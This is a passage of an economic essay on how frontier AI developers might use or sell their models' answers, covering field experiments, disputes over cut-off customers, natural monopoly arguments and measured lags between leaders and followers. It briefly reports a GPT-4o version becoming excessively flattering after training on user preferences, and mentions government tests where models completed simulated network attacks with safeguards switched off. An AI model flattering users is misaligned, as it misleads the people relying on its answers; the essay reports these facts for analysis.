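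A field experiment in Kenya is the closest test of an oracle for business. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen entrepreneurs a business adviser based on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp. The five-month experiment had 640 participants. The adviser only answered questions, and the entrepreneurs decided what to do.

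On average, the adviser had no statistically significant effect on revenue and profits. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. If a business earning $200 a week gained 15% and one earning $100 lost 10%, they would end up with $230 and $90, and the ratio between their earnings would rise from 2 to about 2.6.

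The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which advice they chose to follow. A firm that can ignore an answer shouldn't be worse off for having it, but only if it knows how reliable the answer is. If a struggling shopkeeper gets five plausible suggestions and two would lose money, he needs some business judgement to pick the other three. The support agents had an easier task because they quickly heard complaints about a poor reply, whereas a shopkeeper who cuts prices may not know for months whether it was a mistake.

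All the Kenyan businesses were small, so the experiment compares good and bad performers, not large and small firms. Its results suggest an advantage for large firms only if those firms are generally better at judging advice. They often are, because they can employ specialists and test an idea in a few branches before using it everywhere. But a capable small-business owner might do better with an oracle than a large company whose managers ignore it.

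### Learning where to use it

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups from around the world, suggests that firms can learn some of this ability quite cheaply. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that all the startups got technical training and credits for frontier models. Randomly selected startups also got case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The two groups therefore had equal access to AI and similar technical skills, but differed in how much they knew about where it might be useful.

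The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, especially in strategy and product development. They completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to have paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. These effects are very large for a few case studies, but the programme lasted only ten weeks, and young startups have so little revenue that one new contract can double it. One participant went from no revenue to $40,000 from four customers. The gains were largest among the top 10% of startups, so the typical one probably gained much less than the average.

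One result of the experiment is encouraging for small firms. The startups with the case studies wanted 39.5% less outside investment than the others, even though they were growing faster. If AI reduces the capital a new company needs, a large firm's money becomes less of an advantage. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) also found that startups built around AI have flatter hierarchies but similar valuations, which implies more value per employee. Valuations reflect investors' expectations, though, which could be wrong.

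Less encouragingly, although all the startups had the same AI, learning where to use it raised revenue most among those at the top. In Kenya, the same adviser may have helped strong performers while hurting weak ones. An oracle available to everyone could therefore still produce superstar firms, though they might not be the firms that are large today. If a new company with 20 employees takes a market from an old one with 20,000, power may end up just as concentrated as before.

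### Unequal access and unequal ability

A large firm can get more from AI by having a better system or by making better use of the same one. Suppose an answer would be worth $10m to a firm that could use it fully. A large manufacturer with its own factories can get 80% of that value, and a small competitor 20%. For simplicity, assume that neither firm's gain depends on whether the other has the answer.

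| Who has the answer | Large firm gains | Small firm gains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $8m | $2m | $6m |
| Only the large firm | $8m | $0 | $8m |
| Only the small firm | $0 | $2m | −$2m |

In this example, giving the small firm the same access as the large one narrows the gap only from $8m to $6m. Also raising its ability to 80%, equal to the large firm's, would close the gap. Without access, the higher ability wouldn't help it.

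For ordinary business AI, a lack of skills seems to be a larger obstacle than cost. Baslandze and colleagues asked firms that hadn't invested in AI in 2025 why not. The most common reason, given by 42%, was that the technology was too immature, while 36% said their staff weren't trained to use it and only 18% said it was too expensive. But skills weren't enough to get access to the restricted models of 2026. A small software company with excellent engineers still couldn't use Mythos Preview without an invitation.

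A small firm with a valuable answer can sell it to a larger one. In the example, the small firm could earn $2m by using the answer itself, but the large manufacturer could earn $8m, so both would be better off if the large firm bought it for any price in between. At $5m, the small firm would earn more than twice what it could alone, without owning a factory. The sale is easy if the answer is a molecule the small firm has already patented, but much harder if it is a better way to run the buyer's warehouses, because the buyer will want to hear the answer before paying and can then use it for free.

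## Could a developer outcompete its own customers?

A developer with a powerful oracle can sell the answers or keep them for its own use. The leading developers all sell access to their models, so most of the answers go to their customers. But a developer whose model found a way to make batteries last twice as long might enter the battery business.

### Why answers are hard to sell

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) why information is hard to sell. Buyers want to hear it before they pay, and any buyer can then end the seller's monopoly by passing on copies for almost nothing. Arrow concluded that, without legal protection, owners can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information themselves. Even then they may not earn much, because other people may be better placed to profit from the information.

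Patents only partly protect information. A firm that uses information in its products reveals some of it, and employees take what they know to their next job. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. The discoverer could try to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, but would find it much harder to charge a competitor who reads the result and starts testing similar metals.

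Developers avoid some of this difficulty by selling access to the oracle instead of individual answers. Customers pay before they see an answer and judge its likely value from earlier ones, as Arrow thought buyers of information might. But the price doesn't depend on what each answer is worth. At $40 per million tokens, 10,000 tokens cost 40 cents, whether they contain a holiday plan or the structure of a drug that will earn $1bn. The customer keeps almost all of that $1bn, which gives the developer a reason to look for such answers itself.

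### Selling a weaker version

A developer can also sell some of what it knows and keep the rest. *A monopolistic market for information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1986) studies a single seller whose customers trade shares. The customers' trades reveal part of the information through the share price, which lowers what anyone would pay the seller for it.

They showed that the seller may earn more by adding random errors to the information, ideally different ones for each customer. A seller who knows that a share is worth $120 might tell one client $117 and another $124. Each client is less certain and so bets less, which means the share's market price reveals less of what the seller knows. With many clients, the errors largely cancel out and don't distort the price.

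A developer could do something similar by selling an oracle that is right 80% of the time and keeping a better one for itself. But this argument applies only to answers that lose value when others act on them. For other answers, such as a list of faults in the customer's own software, a less accurate oracle would sell for less. Developers also have ordinary reasons to hold a model back, such as unfinished training. OpenAI was still training its unreleased model when the model solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

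Customers are at greater risk if the seller also wants what they want. Cabrales and Gottardi (2013) modelled a market in which information is useful to competitors and buyers can't verify what the seller tells them. How much buyers learn depends on how much the seller's interests conflict with theirs. When people mostly want different things, someone usually sells the information, but typically in a noisy form. A developer that was bidding for a company would have a reason to tell other bidders that the company was overpriced. It couldn't mislead them in the same way about a mathematical proof, because they could check it.

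### When keeping the answer pays

Suppose an answer would earn *V* for the best-equipped firm if nobody else had it. The developer could earn a fraction *a* of that with its own staff, money and factories. Or it could sell the answer to *n* customers, who each gain *g* when all of them have it and pay the developer a fraction *b* of their gain. It does better to keep the answer if:

*a × V > b × n × g*

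The table shows three invented cases, in which *V* is always $10m and customers pay half of what they gain.

| Answer | Earnings from keeping it | Earnings from selling it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a share price | 90% of $10m = $9m | 20 customers × $0.1m × ½ = $1m |
| New drug molecule | 10% of $10m = $1m | 1 customer × $8m × ½ = $4m |
| Better way to plan deliveries | 0% of $10m = $0 | 200 customers × $0.2m × ½ = $20m |

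The developer would profit more from keeping the share forecast to itself, because trading on it takes little besides money and the gain almost disappears once 20 traders have the forecast. Selling makes more sense for the delivery method, because the developer has no lorries and 200 hauliers can all use the method to save fuel at the same time.

The developer might sell the drug molecule or keep it. If it owned a drug company and could earn 80% of *V*, it would make $8m by keeping the molecule. Nobody would buy a drug company for an extra $4m, but a developer that expected its oracle to find hundreds of such molecules might. Arrow thought large corporations were best placed to do risky research because they can run many small projects at once and absorb the failures. A developer with a good enough oracle would be in that position in several industries.

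A developer still couldn't enter every industry at once. Each would need managers, regulatory approvals, suppliers and years of work, while selling access to an industry's existing firms takes little more than a contract. Customers also know which questions are worth asking in their industry, whereas a developer with no experience of haulage, for example, may not. Computers working on the developer's own questions also can't serve customers at the same time. OpenAI representatives said a customer would have paid $15m for an effort like the one on Navier–Stokes, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. If OpenAI had no spare computers that week, the proof cost it up to $15m in lost sales.

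Developers have expanded furthest into their customers' markets in programming, where they already have the engineers and need no factory. Cursor and Windsurf, coding tools built by startups, run largely on other companies' models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which supply models, now compete with them through Claude Code, Codex and Jules.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has kept part of the benefit of its drug-discovery AI for itself. In 2024, its subsidiaries Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how biological molecules fit together. Outside scientists could use it on a free website, but not for commercial work. Meanwhile, Isomorphic was using it to design drugs, some of them with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis, which own the complementary assets Isomorphic lacks.

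In theory, developers have the most reason to keep answers to themselves in finance, but so far they have visibly sold them instead. Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in 2025 to help analysts research companies, so it competes more with sellers of financial software than with banks. The developer closest to trading is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek lets anyone download its main models, so High-Flyer can't keep those models to itself for long.

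### Cutting off a customer

A developer can also hurt a competing customer by refusing to supply it. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI was buying the startup for $3bn. DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude* quotes Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complaining of "less than five days of notice". Windsurf stopped offering the affected models to its free users, except those who brought their own Claude account. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf also had no direct access to the Claude 4 models on launch day, although Cursor and two other competitors seemed to have it.

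Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan explained the decision to cut Windsurf's access to Claude by saying it would be "odd" for Anthropic to supply OpenAI with its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. But Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that Windsurf was still an independent company as far as anyone publicly knew. Windsurf lost its access over a takeover that OpenAI never completed.

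Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. It said OpenAI's engineers had breached its terms by using Claude Code before GPT-5 launched. Those terms, as quoted by The American Bazaar, forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI didn't deny using Claude but called its use "industry standard". *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI described the purpose as benchmarking and safety. Anthropic said it would still allow access for those two purposes. The companies therefore disagreed mainly about whether OpenAI's testing of Claude counted as using it to build a competing product.

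Taken literally, the ban covers much more than rival models. It would also cover a startup's coding tool built on Claude, because Anthropic sells Claude Code. Anthropic supplied Cursor for years, so it clearly hasn't enforced the ban that way. But as a developer enters more markets, the same wording covers more of its customers.

OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor in 2026. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor for $60bn to get a strong coding agent of its own, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposing 12 November as the end date, and that Cursor wouldn't get OpenAI's next model, Astra.

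OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives distrust as the reason for the decision. OpenAI wrote that after Musk bought Twitter, the company broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, notes that the decision also strengthens Codex. OpenAI may have had both reasons, and nothing public shows which mattered more.

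In the Windsurf and Cursor cases, the developer acted because a competing developer was buying, or had already bought, its customer. Neither case shows a developer cutting off an independent customer to take over its market.

### What the questions give away

A developer may also be able to see what its customers ask. If a battery maker asks 400 questions about one electrolyte, anyone who reads them learns what the firm is planning and roughly how far it has got. The number of questions on each topic is also useful. A developer that notices a sharp rise in questions about tax returns can build a tax product without reading any conversations.

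The best-known dispute over a developer competing with its customers concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge on whether these equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It was a private project, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 15 August 2026 they solved the problem for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and it set its agents to work on all the open ones. Four days later the agents had a proof for Navier–Stokes, also with a smooth force.

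According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work. The word "forced" was a "bright red flag" to him, because he knew of almost nobody else trying that approach. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer. But he also wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and wasn't accusing anyone.

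OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before the pair published it. It said it had given different groups of agents every official version of the problem, two of which allow an outside force. Its agents' result for the Euler equations also differed from the pair's in using no outside force.

Both sides used a force, but this is weak evidence of copying. Quanta Magazine reported that both sides relied heavily on the work of two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the strategy over several years. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the strategy there.

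Some influence from the drafts through training is harder to rule out. OpenAI first wrote that this was unlikely, but that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A draft with the names removed still contains the mathematics. A day later the company told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes both statements. The second covers the August breakthrough but not earlier drafts, and it doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, which could settle the matter from OpenAI's records.

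The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice pushed to leave Alpöge off a joint paper. Bubeck denies this but apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

Nobody disputes that the rumour itself led OpenAI to start. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The mathematician Terence Tao warned that if a rumour can prompt so much computing, researchers may stop sharing promising ideas.

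A developer can therefore profit from customers' questions without copying anything. Suppose trying to solve a problem costs $10m and success is worth $50m. With a 10% chance of success, the attempt brings in $5m on average, so the developer doesn't try. If the developer infers from customers' questions that the problem is nearly solved and the real chance is 40%, the average rises to $20m and the attempt is worth making.

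What a developer can do with a customer's data depends largely on the terms the customer has agreed to. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised not to train on business customers' data by default, while consumers who don't want their data used for training have to change a setting. Live Science couldn't establish which kind of account Buckmaster had. Developers may still be able to see conversations they have promised not to train on, because they may store them for a while to check for misuse.

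Some customers therefore share as little information as they can with the developer. In early 2023 several large banks, including JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, restricted their staff's use of ChatGPT. A trading method is worth money only while it is secret, so a bank may be willing to ask an oracle to summarise a regulation but not to improve its trading method.

This caution can cost a firm money, because an oracle gives worse answers when it has less information. In the product launch example, withholding details that the oracle needs would lower its accuracy from 80% to 60% and cost the firm $18m. If a leak would cost $200m, withholding them makes sense only if sharing would raise the chance of a leak by more than 9 percentage points. For a bank whose trading method is worth $5bn, the threshold is less than half a percentage point.

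No public evidence shows that developers routinely search customers' conversations for business ideas. Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, said that all the labs "read your chats and copy ideas" every day, but Smithsonian Magazine, which reported the remark, included nothing to support it.

### What holds developers back

Competing suppliers are the most visible limit on a developer's ability to outcompete its customers. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that hours after OpenAI's announcement about Cursor, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had refused to sell to a startup that OpenAI might buy, but was willing to supply one that SpaceX, a business partner, had bought. Cursor also had Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July, and its users could still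 connect their own OpenAI accounts.

A contract can give a customer more notice before it loses access. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days, the most its contract allowed, while Windsurf had less than five. But Cursor's contract also let OpenAI cancel after a change of ownership. A large bank can probably negotiate better terms than a startup.

The law offers less protection. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that European rules on changing cloud providers help customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off. Competition law in the United States and Europe generally lets a company choose its customers unless it dominates its market. As long as several developers sell similar models, a customer that lost access to one developer's models would struggle to show that the developer was dominant.

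Reputation may matter more than either. Suppose a developer earns $100m a year from each of 50 industries, and could earn $300m by entering one of them. Its net gain would be $200m, because it would lose the $100m it now earns there. It would lose that gain if customers in two other industries left because they feared being next. But leaving would be practical only if another developer's model was nearly as good.

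## How long could one firm keep its lead?

Customers' ability to find a nearly equal model elsewhere depends on the lag, the time between one party gaining a capability and others matching it. A developer whose rivals catch up in a month has little time to profit from better answers, but if catching up took ten years, the developer could enter several industries before anyone matched it.

### Why a lead might last

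One argument concerns fixed costs, which a firm pays however many customers it serves. Training a frontier model is expensive, but answering one more question with it is cheap. Suppose training costs $1bn and each answer costs one cent. A developer that supplies 100 billion answers spends $2bn, or two cents an answer. If two developers train their own models and split the market equally, each spends $1.5bn on 50 billion answers, or three cents an answer. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. If *C(Q)* is the cost of supplying a quantity *Q*, the condition is:

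*C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)*

The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the AI industry are monopolies or near-monopolies. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain how rising computing costs could strengthen this tendency. Spending on computing for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year. If that continued for three years while revenue stayed flat, a market that could once pay for 27 frontier models could pay for only one. But revenue is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra couldn't say whether revenue or spending would grow faster.

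Revenue can also help a leading firm stay ahead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a loop in which computing power leads to better models, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for the next generation of infrastructure. A developer in second place can escape this disadvantage only if investors cover the difference, which they have often been willing to do.

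Customers may supply data as well as money, because a developer can train its next model on their conversations. Korinek and Vipra worry less about this loop than about habit, since people who are used to one chatbot may not bother to try another. They note that user data isn't the main source of improvement, and they cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data can even favour the firm that is behind if each extra batch adds much less than the one before.

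A large lead can shrink quickly. In September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, Vipra and Korinek (2023) wrote in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models would have "a tendency towards natural monopoly". By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people compare two replies without knowing which model wrote each. OpenAI was still first, but people preferred its best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI was third, 17 months after its founding. The revised paper still describes rising costs as a growing force towards natural monopoly, but it calls the market at that time fiercely competitive.

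### Asking an oracle how to build a better one

Korinek and Vipra add a mechanism that railways and social networks don't have, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer can use its best model to help build the next one, by asking it for research ideas or having it write code. If its model is better than its rivals', the developer will make faster progress and may pull further ahead. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, leading to what the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

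Suppose the leading developer needs 12 months to make its next generation of models, and each new generation lets its staff finish the next in two-thirds of the time. The first four generations then take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months. A rival follows the same schedule six months behind. When the leader finishes its first new generation, the rival is halfway to its own. When the leader finishes its fourth, after 29 months, the rival is about halfway from its second to its third. The rival is still six months behind, but its distance from the leader has grown from half a generation to about one and a half.

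The loop is weaker if progress gets harder. If each generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the extra work exactly cancels the help from the better model, and every generation takes 12 months. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that the leader can pull away only as long as the difficulty doesn't rise too fast.

Rivals can also use whatever the leader sells. OpenAI's engineers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, until Anthropic cut off their access. The leader's advantage from the loop therefore depends mainly on how much better its internal model is than the one it sells. To get the most from the loop, a developer would keep its best research model to itself and give up the revenue from selling it.

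### Why followers might keep up

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute the arguments about fixed costs and data. They accept that training a frontier model is expensive, but think the market is so large that a training cost of $1bn doesn't keep competitors out. GPT-4 cost roughly $100m to train and, by some guesses, GPT-5 cost $1bn. Serving ChatGPT's users cost perhaps $5bn, and OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13bn in 2025.

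Goldstein and Salib's more important argument is that a follower pays much less than the leader did. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1bn to train today would cost $125m in two years. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which was far better than GPT-4, for just over $5m. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research that made the cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's run for about $5m because DeepSeek has already done the research.

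They also rely on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing used to train it. Performance improves slowly as computing increases, so a small improvement at the frontier is very expensive and a slightly worse model is far cheaper. If a model's error falls by 11% every time its developer uses ten times as much computing, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing has an error only 12% higher.

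Goldstein and Salib think data from user conversations has become almost irrelevant to improving models. Developers now rely largely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely. Engineers can create these problems without any customers. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

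Barnett (2026) also sees little reason for competition authorities to intervene yet, because the large platforms compete with each other and with specialised developers. The usage figures support this. Akimitsu (2026) calculates the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, for each part of the AI supply chain. Usage of frontier models scores about 1,150, the same as a market with eight or nine equal firms and well below the 1,800 above which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. Chip production is much more concentrated. The packaging of advanced chips scores 8,100 because one firm does about 90% of it, and the most advanced chip-printing machines score the maximum of 10,000 because one company makes them all. A follower that knows how to train a model may therefore still be unable to get the chips.

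Neither side thinks user data matters very much, and both judge training costs against the size of the market. They differ mainly over which competitors count. Goldstein and Salib include models that are six months behind, and point out that a frontier developer can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no free model can do. A company that wants help with customer complaints may have hardly any such tasks. But for two companies racing to patent the same molecule, the tasks that only the newest model can do may be the only ones worth paying for, since a 12% difference in average error could decide which company finds the molecule first.

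Their reply also doesn't rule out the research loop. Training costs that halve every eight months help followers only if they learn the cheaper methods. If an oracle found better methods for one developer, and that developer kept them secret, only that developer's costs would fall.

### How long rivals have taken

The best measurements of a firm's lead come from computer security, because governments repeatedly test AI models on it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On 30 April 2026, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

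Ten attempts are too few to show that either model is better, or that they are equal. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks and found a larger difference. Measured against the trend since early 2025, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead and GPT-5.5 only two or three. By that measure, OpenAI was still about four months behind at the usual pace of progress.

The lag is longer for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Open-weight models also lag in overall capabilities. CAISI, the US government's testing body, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 to be similar overall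 to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on three new simulated networks. The Chinese developer Moonshot had released Kimi in October and published its parameters in November.

| Follower | What it was compared with | Type of test | Lag |
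|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | AISI's 32-step attack | Under a month |
| GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Epoch AI's combined security benchmarks | About four months of progress still to make up |
| Open-weight models, 2025 | Closed models | Security | 6–10 months |
| Open-weight models, July 2026 | Closed models | Security | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Closed models | Security | 6–7 months |
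| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | AISI's three new networks | 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |

In April, Anthropic expected other developers to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's security skills. On 2 June, it wrote that "many other AI companies" would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had already come close by then, so the forecast was too slow for the nearest rival. It was about right for open-weight models, since Kimi's parameters came out between five and six months later. The tests clearly show that two companies have caught up, but it is harder to say whether "many" have, and the period Anthropic gave runs until June 2027.

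By the time Kimi matched Mythos 5, two OpenAI models had moved ahead of both. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, solved that network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had put on general sale in July, had failed every time.

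These lags are all measured from a model's announcement or release, but its developer has it sooner. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview several weeks before its April announcement, while people who relied on open-weight models had to wait until November for a model of that class. If a developer uses a model privately for three months and an open-weight model matches it five months after release, the developer has had an eight-month lead over anyone who depends on open models. Outsiders can't measure this private period, because developers rarely publish when an unreleased model first reached a given level of capability.

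### How rivals catch up

Published research used to be the easiest way for rivals to catch up. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Korinek and Vipra report that most developers shared their findings on model design quite freely until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, then became more secretive as competition increased. DeepSeek still published a technical report on its V3 model, so a newcomer today may learn more from what trailing firms publish than from what the leaders do.

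Knowledge also moves when people change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its model briefly topped the leaderboard in March 2024. Newcomers usually have to hire from the leading developers and pay extra, because few people have the experience and researchers like to work where there is the most computing power. Job changes can also strengthen companies that are already large. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI in exchange for a $650m licensing deal.

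Rivals can also make the same discovery independently, so secrecy offers little protection when they are all working towards the same thing. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees skill at cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. OpenAI could therefore catch up by improving its own models, without needing to know how Anthropic had built Mythos. It came close within a month, although Anthropic hadn't named it among the partners allowed to use Mythos Preview.

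Distillation is the most disputed way for followers to catch up. A follower sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and any reasoning it shows, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This avoids much of the trial and error the leader went through. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026).

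Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

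The answer affects how long a lead can last, because rivals can't distil a model without getting outputs from it. If the official is right, a developer could lengthen its lead considerably by keeping its best model private. If independent progress matters more, withholding the model would reduce the developer's sales without slowing its rivals much. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is consistent with both explanations. It came four months after Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model, which left time for distillation, but that was also about when the earlier trend in open-weight models would have led us to expect it. Distilled models also tend to do better on standard tests than in other work, so if the followers rely heavily on distillation, they may be further behind than the table suggests.

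### Why six months is not a fixed gap

A lag in months doesn't show how much better the leader's model is. That depends on how fast the technology improves. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms make AI about six times as efficient each year, so that after twelve months a developer needs only a sixth of the computing to reach the same capability. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year and a rival is *L* months behind, the gap between them is:

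*gap = g^(L/12)*

With *g* at 6 and a lag of six months, the gap is the square root of 6, or about 2.4, so the rival needs 2.4 times as much computing as the leader to train an equally good model. If efficiency improved 36-fold a year, the same lag would produce a gap of 6. To keep the gap at 2.4, the rival would have to halve its lag to three months.

| Improvement per year | Gap after a 3-month lag | Gap after a 6-month lag | Gap after a 12-month lag |
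|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (costs halve every eight months) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 36-fold | 2.4 | 6 | 36 |

Goldstein and Salib's figure, a halving every eight months, is the slowest in the table. Faster progress helps their argument because it makes last year's model cheaper to copy, but it also makes a six-month-old model a worse substitute for the newest one.

Security tests allow a similar calculation. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been every eight months. At the newer rate, task length grows almost sixfold a year, and a leading model can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as a model six months behind can. The lag of open-weight models fell from a midpoint of 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 months in July 2026. If task length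 had kept doubling every 4.7 months, that would have cut the gap from about 3.3 times to 2.3 times. But if the doubling time had dropped to about 3.2 months, the gap would be as wide as before. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above its earlier trends, though it wasn't clear whether they were the start of a faster one.

There is now evidence that progress has sped up for at least one developer. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest that the decline should have slowed.

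METR's figure can't simply replace *g* in the formula, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computing power. The 36-fold rate in the table is only an illustration. But AISI found in December that the time lag of open-weight models had broadly held since July, and if the frontier was moving faster over those months, the same lag means a larger gap in capability. The intelligence feedback loop would also produce this kind of acceleration, though the loss figures alone can't show whether AI research assistance caused it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) suggests that AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

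In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had driven the growth in capabilities in recent years more than extra computing had. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

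This weakens the argument from fixed costs, since the final training run is a smaller obstacle than outsiders believed. But catching up may still be expensive. If the advantage comes from algorithms, a follower has to learn them, copy their results by distillation or discover them itself, and discovery requires many experiments. A developer with ten times as many computers can test ten times as many ideas, including those its oracle suggests. The lead would then depend less on paying for one enormous training run and more on running the most experiments and keeping the results secret.

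### From a better model to higher profits

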